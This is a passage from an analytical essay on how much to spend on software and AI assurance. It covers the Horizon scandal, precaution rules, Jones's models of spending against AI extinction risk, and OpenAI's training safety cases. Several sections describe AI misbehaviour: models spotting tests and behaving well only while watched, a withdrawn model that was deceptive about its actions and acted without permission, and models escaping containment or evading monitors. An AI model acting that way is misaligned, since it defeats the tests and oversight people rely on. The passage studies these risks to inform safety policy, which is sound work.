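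Judged by total cost, what happened was wrong. It's hard to believe that finding the bugs, or investigating the subpostmasters' complaints properly, would have cost anything close to £1.7 billion. The scandal is therefore not an argument against the economic rule, as long as someone counts the harm to the subpostmasters. For years the Post Office didn't count it, and the rule's premises about repair and liability failed too.

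Suppose instead that making Horizon reliable would have cost millions of customers £3 billion in total, and that the harm to subpostmasters still came to £2 billion. The rule would then favor leaving the bugs in place, and innocent people would go to prison because preventing this was too expensive. Few people would accept that, whatever the exact sums.

A defender could reply, with good reason, that it would have been far cheaper to stop treating Horizon's figures as proof of guilt. The assurance that software needs depends on what people will do with its output, since an unexplained shortfall does little damage if it leads to a recount but can ruin a life if it goes before a jury. But the reply succeeds only because the cheaper precaution existed. When better evidence would be expensive to obtain, criminal courts acquit defendants rather than convict them on weak evidence. That protection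 comes from a rule about how the state may treat people, and nobody recalculates it for each case.

Horizon also shows that a promise of compensation may be worth little. According to City AM's *Post Office scandal*, Williams wrote that the schemes were meant to put subpostmasters in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Money can do that for someone who repaid a false shortfall of £5,000, if it arrives with interest, but not for someone who went to prison or whose marriage ended. A person whose conviction has been overturned can accept a fixed £600,000, but a court can't calculate what would restore twenty years under suspicion.

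Payment has also been slow. The wrongful convictions ran from 1999 to 2015, and the department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* shows that £490 million of the total was paid in the previous 11 months. Early in 2026, claims that needed a full assessment were taking an average of 450 days. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a slow and adversarial process in which lawyers and litigation funders took a large part of some settlements. In October 2026 the government announced an independent review for people who believed their fixed offers were too low.

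Most of the people who paid had not caused the harm. The government owns the Post Office, so the cost falls on taxpayers. Fujitsu had admitted a moral obligation to contribute but had not yet paid anything at the time of The Justice Gap's report.

The subpostmasters had chosen to run a post office, but they had not chosen its software or agreed to bear the risk of its errors. Williams found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon was capable of error. People who don't know about a risk can't consent to it or demand a higher income for bearing it.

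### Keating's argument for more precaution

If some harms are unlike ordinary costs, developers may have to take more care than the economic optimum requires. Gregory Keating, a legal philosopher, argued for this in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003). In outline, his argument is:

1. Death and severe injury take away a person's ability to lead a life of their own, and money can't restore it.
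2. Omitting a precaution usually produces ordinary gains, such as lower prices, which people can do without or get in some other way.
3. Enough small gains to many people therefore don't make up for a devastating injury to one.
4. So anyone who creates a significant risk of devastating injury should keep reducing it after further precautions have stopped paying for themselves.

Keating argues that this duty would not forbid driving, even though every road eventually kills someone, because the duty has two limits. It covers only significant risks, so a tiny chance of death doesn't trigger it. It also requires only what is feasible, meaning as much precaution as people can take without ending a worthwhile activity. He finds both limits in American workplace law. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had to find a significant risk before it could act. In a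 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court ruled that the regulator then had to protect workers as far as feasible, without a cost-benefit test.

In the earlier worked example, with $1,000 million at stake, the economic optimum on the first returns curve was to spend $9.2 million and leave a 0.2% (1 in 500) chance of failure. Suppose the failure would kill people and any chance above 1 in 10,000 counts as significant. Under Keating's standard, the developer should spend $15.2 million, which lowers the chance to 1 in 10,000, and may then stop. If spending more than $12 million would make the product unviable, the developer may stop at $12 million, leaving a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure.

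That last case is awkward for him, because two products can be equally dangerous and the maker of the less profitable one is allowed to leave its users at five times the risk. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner made this kind of objection in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), arguing that what an industry can afford has little to do with how much protection people should have. The extra spending, from $9.2 million to $15.2 million, also costs $6 million but reduces the expected loss by only $1.9 million.

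Keating's side can answer the second point by asking where the other $4.1 million would have gone. The critics are right to want it back if it would have paid for safer hospitals, but his third step applies if it would have made a program slightly cheaper for people who were in no danger. The objection about profitability is harder to answer. A regulator could reduce the problem by refusing to license a product that can't meet the threshold, unless people badly need what it does.

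### The British rule of gross disproportion

British safety law falls between Keating's position and the economist's. The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which also underlies the software standard IEC 61508, got its usual interpretation in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A rock fall in an underground roadway had killed a miner, and the Board argued that it was not reasonably practicable to support every road in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could omit a precaution only if this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk, so that the risk was insignificant in comparison. The Board had not shown this, and the miner's widow won.

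Unlike the Hand formula, the rule requires the owner to take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it saves. The owner also has to prove that the cost is excessive, whereas under the Hand formula the victim normally has to prove that the precaution was worth taking.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, illustrates gross disproportion with two extremes. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it saved five workers from bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people. The regulator has never fixed a single ratio for the cases in between. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested that costs could reach about three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times the benefits for high risks to the public.

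Applying such a factor on the first returns curve is the same as multiplying the loss by it. With $1,000 million at stake, the results are as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Factor | Effort | Chance of failure | Expected loss left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.2% | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 0.07% | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 14.0 |

Even with a factor of ten, spending stops at a definite point. That factor makes a failure ten times less likely and costs society $2.8 million more than the optimum. Because underestimating the loss costs more than overestimating it on this curve, a developer who doubts its own estimates could adopt a factor above one for economic reasons, even if it doesn't think lives are special.

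Seen this way, the British rule mostly puts a higher price on a life. Multiplying the benefit of a precaution by three has the same effect as raising the value of a statistical life from $10 million to $30 million, and the juror who didn't want to be treated as a number could still object. But the regulator also sets limits that don't depend on comparing costs and benefits. Under its guidance, a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million, the regulator normally asks for nothing more unless an obvious and reasonable improvement is available. It also expects firms to follow established good practice first, and doesn't let them use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less.

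These limits are harder to apply to software than to mines. A mine owner can use past accidents to estimate how often roofs collapse, but testing often can't show that a new program's failures are rare enough.

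## How much spending the argument supports for advanced AI

Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Nobody could repair such a failure, and no court could make the developer pay for it. The economic rule can still give a spending level if someone puts a price on the loss. The economist Charles Jones does this for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

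Jones considers two kinds of disaster. People might use AI to do enormous harm, for example by designing a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or humans might lose control of a system much more capable than they are. He asks how much of national income should go to mitigation, meaning anything that makes these disasters less likely. Mitigation includes verification, but it could also include slower development and a focus on narrow uses of AI such as medical research. A large mitigation budget would therefore not justify an equally large budget for testing and proof.

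### Jones's model

In the model, people divide their income between consumption now and lowering a one-time risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation, so the left side is the ratio of mitigation spending to consumption. On the right, η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ (delta) is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. This is the marginal rule from the earlier worked examples, with the loss measured in years of consumption.

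Jones first tries cautious values. He sets η at 0.01, so doubling the spending would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. He sets δ at 1%. He uses 180 for v, because American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three implies that the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP on mitigation.

He then replaces the fixed η with a returns curve. In his baseline, spending can eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. The disaster, if it happens, comes after ten years. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year until then, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results.

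| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can eliminate at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

The best budget is smaller than the baseline when spending is less effective, because a dollar that does very little isn't worth spending. It is also smaller when spending is more effective, because the country needs fewer dollars when each one does a lot.

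Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. With no weight on future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he gave weight to a future population as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4%.

Jones compares these figures with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That suggests people will accept large costs to avoid death, though he concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

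### Counting all ten years of the cost

These percentages seem too high given Jones's inputs. He calculates that removing all the removable risk in his baseline would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40% of a year's GDP.

The mismatch appears to arise because, in the model, ten years of spending reduce the risk but only one year of spending reduces consumption. I can reproduce Jones's 15.8% on that basis. Counting all ten years of spending against consumption gives the same answer as dividing the risk by ten. The table below applies both methods to a range of risks and keeps his other baseline assumptions.

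| Risk without mitigation | Best spending, Jones's method (% of GDP a year) | Best spending, charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 33 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 40 | 15.8 |

At a 1% risk, the first dollar now buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the baseline no longer supports spending. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more still has an argument for enormous spending.

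The same change lowers the cautious estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year. That estimate stays above zero because it uses a different returns curve. With a fixed η, every doubling of the budget cuts the risk by the same proportion, so the first few billion dollars reduce it a lot. In the baseline, the first few billion reduce the risk hardly more per dollar than the next few hundred billion. Either curve could be right, and if η is fixed, a country facing a 1% risk should spend tens of billions, while under the baseline it should spend nothing.

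### How much the spending achieves

Jones finds that even the first dollar isn't worth spending if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in his baseline. Cases like these account for the one-third of his simulations in which optimal spending was zero.

Jones had to assume how effective spending would be, because nobody has measured it. His simulations range from spending having no effect to a year's GDP removing 99% of the removable risk. This is a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the 8.1% average depends on the range he chose, and no data favor that range over another.

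It may be more useful to ask how much a given budget would have to achieve. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. A program that spent that much every year for ten years would cost $1 trillion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the program would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%.

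On Jones's baseline curve, spending $1 trillion lowers the risk of extinction by only about 0.01 points. No experiment could detect a difference that small, because we can't observe many civilizations and count how many go extinct. Developers can measure how often an AI system does something dangerous in a test, but to use that rate to set spending, they would also have to know how such behavior affects the chance of extinction.

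A $10 million review of one AI system is worth buying if it lowers the risk by one in 340 million. One could plausibly say that of almost any review, even one that achieves nothing. When the loss is this large, nearly every proposed check passes the rule, so the rule gives developers little help in choosing among them. They would do better to compare the checks and buy the ones that seem to reduce the risk most per dollar.

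### Estimates of the risk and of current spending

Jones's baseline risk of 1% is lower than many AI researchers' estimates. In a survey he cites, published in 2024, the median estimate among more than 2,500 researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and the averages were above 10%. Estimates were lower in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting ordinary events. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the risk is far higher in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

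These numbers are opinions about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record. The superforecasters have shown their skill on questions that resolve within a few years, and the researchers' knowledge of AI doesn't make them good at forecasting its effects. On the baseline curve, with everyone's ten-year cost counted in full, a risk of 0.38% justifies no spending, while a risk of 10% justifies almost a sixth of GDP.

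In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones argued that even a 1% risk would justify large spending, so people don't have to believe the risk is 90% before acting. He said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The interview gives no figure for current spending.

Estimates of current spending are poor. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post from October 2025, claims a shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. The post puts Jones's recommendation at roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. If the shortfall is relative to that range, current spending is below $1.5 billion a year, and possibly below $290 million. The post, written with the help of AI, is weak evidence for a precise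 total.

Safety spending is hard to total partly because training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count the cost as either safety or product spending. But even if the true total were $15 billion, ten times the post's upper figure, it would be about a quarter of the $56 billion that the cautious formula supports after charging for all ten years.

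### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme losses

Jones treats extinction as a very large but finite loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), the economist Martin Weitzman questioned whether the expected loss from a catastrophe has to be finite, using global warming as his example. He guessed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and stressed that nobody could know these figures.

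His argument starts from the rarity of extreme events, which leaves people few observations from which to learn how bad things can get. A careful forecaster therefore has to allow for outcomes that vary more widely than past data suggest. Averaging over the possible amounts of variation produces a fat tail, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a 1% chance, and each loss ten times as large is a fifth as likely. The first loss adds $10 million to the expected loss, the next adds $20 million and the one after that $40 million, so the total grows without limit. If each loss ten times as large were instead a twentieth as likely, the additions would start at $10 million and halve each time, and the total would never pass $20 million.

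Weitzman's own result, known as the dismal theorem, is about welfare. People can't lose more than everything they have, but in standard economic models, the value of one more unit of consumption rises without limit as they approach having nothing. With a fat tail, this value can rise faster than the probability of such large losses falls. Weitzman showed that people should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. No finite amount of data removes the problem.

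The theorem would make a rule based on expected loss unusable. If the expected loss is infinite both before and after a check, the developer cannot calculate how much the check saves and never reaches a point at which to stop checking. Weitzman got a finite answer by limiting the loss, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. But the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set.

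William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he considered an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If losing everything is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the chance of a collision is far smaller than one in a trillion trillion. Societies don't behave this way, and he thought it more realistic to treat such a loss as extremely bad but finite.

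He also looked for fat tails in economic output data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe declines were common, especially in poor countries, but the worst ones were too rare for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. This is decent evidence about wars and economic collapses, but much weaker evidence about a new technology that might leave no survivors, because every country in the data had survivors.

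Nordhaus's most useful point for assurance is that an infinite expected loss doesn't always make it impossible to choose a policy. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they wouldn't affect how much to spend on stopping smaller ones. He suggests a test, using the example of how far from a fault line people should be allowed to build. An analyst first plans for the earthquakes expected once in 100 years, then adds those expected once in 1,000 years, and so on. The analyst can stop once the recommended distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, there is no best policy.

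In the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) wrote that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In the same journal issue, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to any particular formal version of them.

Nordhaus seems right that the rule can still work for AI. Jones's price on extinction is the kind of limit that Nordhaus and Weitzman both discuss, so his expected loss is finite and his model has an optimum. Weitzman is right that much of the result then depends on the choice of limit. If the future might hold a thousand times as many lives as the present and each counts equally, the $10 million review has to lower the risk by only one in 340 billion. A developer could use that limit to argue for almost any expense, and there is no agreed figure to replace it.

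### The first critical attempt

A high price on extinction doesn't capture everything that makes it different from other failures. Most engineering relies on trying something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that this method will fail when it matters most. His argument concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It runs roughly as follows:

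1. Developers can safely test and correct a system that is too weak to do great harm.
2. A powerful enough system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and nobody would get to try again.
3. A method that works on weak systems may fail on powerful ones, because power changes what a system can do and what it has reason to do.
4. So the method has to work the first time developers use it on a system that powerful.

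The argument depends mostly on its third step. Good results on earlier systems could be misleading evidence about a later one. For example, a weak system might cooperate with its developers because resisting would fail, while a stronger one with the same goals might resist and succeed. A system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

Defenders of gradual deployment reply that developers can learn a great deal before the critical attempt. OpenAI argued in 2023 that releasing steadily more capable systems gives society time to adapt and developers a chance to learn from experience. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's concerns, objected in 2022 that having only one critical attempt doesn't prevent developers from learning from earlier experiments and failures.

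The disagreement is largely about how much of the danger appears in weaker systems first. Suppose the critical system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone if developers learned nothing from earlier ones, and that they learn enough from each of ten smaller failures to remove a fifth of the remaining risk from causes that appear in weaker systems. If all the risk comes from such causes, it falls to 1.1%. If half of it comes from causes that appear only in the critical system, the total falls only to 5.5%, and no number of smaller failures could bring it below 5%.

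Gradual deployment works only if smaller failures come before the fatal one and share its causes. People also have to notice and understand those failures, and repair their causes, before building something much more powerful. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into other organizations' computers, which suggests that some warnings do come early. It is harder to know whether developers will use them well. A company that sees a system misbehave may train it until the misbehavior stops appearing. The problem may then be gone, or the system may have become better at hiding it.

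Yudkowsky's argument rules out this kind of learning only if the step from harmless to deadly is sudden, or if the most important flaws stay hidden until after it. Neither is certain. But the argument still affects the rule if some learning is possible. If even a small part of the danger appears only at the critical attempt, developers have to deal with that part beforehand, and the case for releasing software and fixing it later doesn't cover it.

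Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has worked on risks from AI, suggested preparing for this by practicing getting things right the first time. People are used to trial and error, so they may be bad at tasks that don't allow it and may not know which methods help. For example, a team could write a complicated program that it is allowed to run only once. If 100 teams tried this, half using formal proof and half using extra review, the results would show which method worked better on that task.

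This is a cheap way to directly compare what different methods achieve, and such comparisons are missing almost everywhere else in assurance. The results would be valuable if the skill carries over from small tasks to large ones. It may not carry over for AI, because nobody has a full specification of good behavior for a system more capable than people, whereas a programmer usually knows what a correct program should do. Even the Space Shuttle's programmers, who had a detailed specification and could run their code on the ground as often as they liked, left errors that took decades to find.

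### What waiting would cost

Extra assurance also takes time, and if AI would have saved lives, some people will die because of the delay. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI, supposing that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). With a higher γ, a second car adds less to a person's life.

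| γ | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, people with γ at 2 or 3 would accept little risk of death for more wealth, because they already have most of what wealth can give them. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1% for γ = 2 and 2.6% for γ = 3. In the last column, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People accept a much larger risk in this case because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

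Caring about future generations doesn't necessarily lead to more caution in the model. If the same number of people are born every year and live twice as long, the population eventually doubles. Jones notes that someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that doubling. Many people would find this hard to accept. Jones acknowledges that they may see a 10% chance of everyone dying as worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a difference his model doesn't capture.

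The model also compares using AI now with never using it, but the practical choice is often between using it now and using it later. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer lower the risk. Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the original code and found that a pause is worthwhile for some input values.

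The rule for when to stop testing also applies to advanced AI, with lives in place of dollars. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay means an extra 0.5% of the population dies. Ignoring economic growth and future generations, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and each year of safety work removes a fifth of what remains. The first year removes 2 points, the seventh just over 0.5 and the eighth about 0.4, so developers should wait seven years and then proceed with a risk of about 2.1%. If each year of work removed only 4% of the remaining risk, they shouldn't wait at all, because even the first year would remove only 0.4 points.

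Most of the people who would die during a delay are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would favor a longer wait. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent could favor a much longer wait. AI might also save fewer lives than Jones supposes, or save them through narrow medical systems that carry little risk of extinction. Developers could then release those systems and delay the rest.

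## What verification of advanced AI can deliver and who would pay for it

The case for spending heavily on AI safety depends on what the money buys. Developers can already pay for tests of a model's abilities and behavior, evaluations by outsiders, and written arguments that a model is safe enough. Some researchers hope to add mathematical proof. Each supports a narrower claim than "this system is safe", and developers have much better reasons to pay for some than others.

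### What tests can show

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. If skilled testers try hard to get the model to do it and fail, the developer has decent evidence that the model can't. But the testers may have missed instructions or tools that would have let the model succeed, and the developer can infer little from the result about the next, more capable model. If the model succeeds, the developer needs some other reason to think it is safe.

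A behavior test gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. If the model completes 30,000 tasks without misbehaving, the earlier arithmetic for failure-free testing gives 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar tasks. If users then give it 10 million tasks a day, it could still misbehave almost 1,000 times a day.

The result also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. In tasks it takes to be real, it misbehaves 1% of the time. The testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, and running more tests would not correct the error.

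Tests can miss whole kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long tasks. When a limited group of staff used it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and later restored limited access. This supports the case for learning from gradual use, though the new tests cover only the kinds of failure staff had already seen.

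Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, have less reason than the developer to hope for a good result. This makes their results more credible but doesn't change what a test can establish. The evaluators also depend on the developer for access and time. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that outside organizations could evaluate its models during training and development, which should let them find problems before a release date is near.

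A test reduces risk only if its result can change what the developer does. A test result apparently changed OpenAI's plans in September 2026, when the company canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

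### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Test results need an argument to connect them to a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
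- The system might be able to, but control measures would stop it.
- The system could cause one despite those measures, but it is trustworthy and won't.
- AI advisers that people have good reason to believe say the system is safe.

Capability tests can provide fairly direct evidence that a model is unable to do something. As models improve, developers can no longer argue inability and have to rely on the other arguments, which have weaker evidence behind them.

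OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, describes what a safety case for reinforcement learning should contain. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behavior at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

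The technical guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard. The recommended work below comes from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site.

| Safeguard | Recommended work | Claim it supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Review training tasks and grading; track whether models notice tests | Training doesn't reward the forms of cheating that reviewers know | How the model behaves in situations unlike its training |
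| Containment | Isolate the model, then have models attack the isolation | The models that tried to get out failed | That a more capable model would fail too |
| Monitoring | Watch activity live; keep records nobody can alter | Staff will catch known kinds of misbehavior | That they will catch new kinds, or catch them in time |

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model tries to escape in 10% of training runs, containment fails in 1% of those attempts, and monitoring misses 10% of escapes. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 10,000. If a model clever enough to break containment also evades monitoring half the time, the rate rises to five in 10,000. Separately written versions of a program often fail on the same difficult inputs, and a capable model looking for weaknesses could make safeguard failures even more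 correlated.

Response time matters too. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. By November, it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Most of the remaining delay would come from people deciding whether to give the command. Under the September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody answered a priority alert in time.

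The guidelines are also meant to keep a team from approving its own optimistic argument. According to 卜, another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the leaders responsible for the run answer for it in their performance reviews.

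These measures are cheap compared with a large training run, and a veto is harder to argue down than a probability estimate. But the people holding the vetoes all work for a company that wants the run to finish. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He wants attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He doubts that even fully implementing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

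The guidelines cover training but not deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context, so a developer needs a new safety case when a model moves from an isolated research computer to a customer's office. As reported, the guidelines also resemble the list of objectives in DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, more than a demonstration that risk is below a stated limit. A developer could complete every item without knowing how much risk remains.

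OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, and that these requirements slow the release of models.

### Proofs about AI systems

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something closer to the seL4 proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

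- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it won't.

They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. They also think systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive with systems that lack them.

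Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that nobody can model the world well enough. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules, and even if they did, software could not get accurate enough data to apply them. He recommended extreme skepticism about claims that proof will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. A talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly objects that the developer would still have to convince people that the world model matches the world, and might do better to list the dangers and examine each one directly.

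Cheaper proofs would not remove the risk from a wrong world model, just as they would not remove the risk from a mistaken specification. If there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, and a 2% chance of disaster when it does, the overall risk is at least 0.1%, however good the proof is.

Steve Omohundro, who had argued with Max Tegmark that provable safety was the only path to controllable advanced AI, agreed with most of Dickson's points but not his conclusion. He doesn't expect proofs about the inner workings of today's large language models to be practical. He would instead prove properties of a gatekeeper, a simpler program placed between the AI system and the equipment it can use. Omohundro stresses that a weakness in one component can spread through a whole system. For self-driving cars, he thinks manufacturers will have to supply certificates of their safety analyses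 that a computer can check.

The gatekeeper proposal seems right where harm has a simple definition. For example, a developer could prove that a laboratory machine never starts work without a valid electronic approval. It would be far harder to prove that whoever grants the approvals recognizes every dangerous request. Harm is also hard to define for a general-purpose assistant, because almost any message could be harmful in some context.

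Guarantees also have a theoretical limit. Computer scientists have proved that, under their definitions, a system that is both accurate and trusted to be accurate can't reason at a human level, because it can't solve some problems that a person can easily solve and prove the answer to. The proof resembles Gödel's and Turing's results about the limits of mathematics and computation. It is little reason to give up on gatekeepers, since they don't need to reason like people.

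Containment may be the best place to spend money on proof now. The programs that isolate a model from the internet are ordinary software, and seL4 shows that people can prove strong properties of such programs. Staff could still set up a proven program incorrectly, so the developer would have to verify the configuration as well.

### Fines compared with revenue

A developer may know which assurance would reduce risk and still have little financial reason to buy it. Three laws set fines for developers of the most capable models. The last column compares each maximum fine with annual revenue of $20 billion, a level OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualized revenue had passed in 2025.

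| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 79 minutes |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |

The European fine rises with a company's revenue, while the two American fines become a smaller share of revenue as the company grows. All three mainly punish breaches of legal duties, such as failing to report a serious incident, and don't measure the harm done.

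A small fine can be enough to enforce a duty that costs little to meet. Writing an incident report costs far less than a $1 million fine, so a developer that expects to be caught if it doesn't write one should write it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the California law and the European code of practice. But a fine large enough to make a company publish a document may not be large enough to make it delay a model for a month.

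Suppose a failure would do $100 billion of harm, the developer expects to lose only the maximum fine, and assurance follows the first returns curve from the earlier worked example. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the developer spends nothing on assurance. If it is $600 million, which is 3% of $20 billion, the developer spends $8.2 million and leaves a 0.33% chance of failure. The best amount for society is $18.4 million, which leaves a 0.002% chance. In practice the developer would also lose customers and face lawsuits, so the fine is only part of its incentive. But when the harm is very large, the fine can't close much of the gap between the developer's other losses and the total harm.

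### The cost of waiting alone

Competition can reduce assurance even below the level that would serve the developers themselves. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to delay a model for a month of extra checking. The checking would cut each developer's own expected losses by $200 million. If both wait, the delay costs each of them $50 million. If only one waits, it loses $500 million in business to the other. The table shows one developer's gain, in millions of dollars.

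| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 150 | −300 |
| Developer releases | 500 | 0 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and gain nothing. If both had to wait, each would gain $150 million, not counting any benefit to the public.

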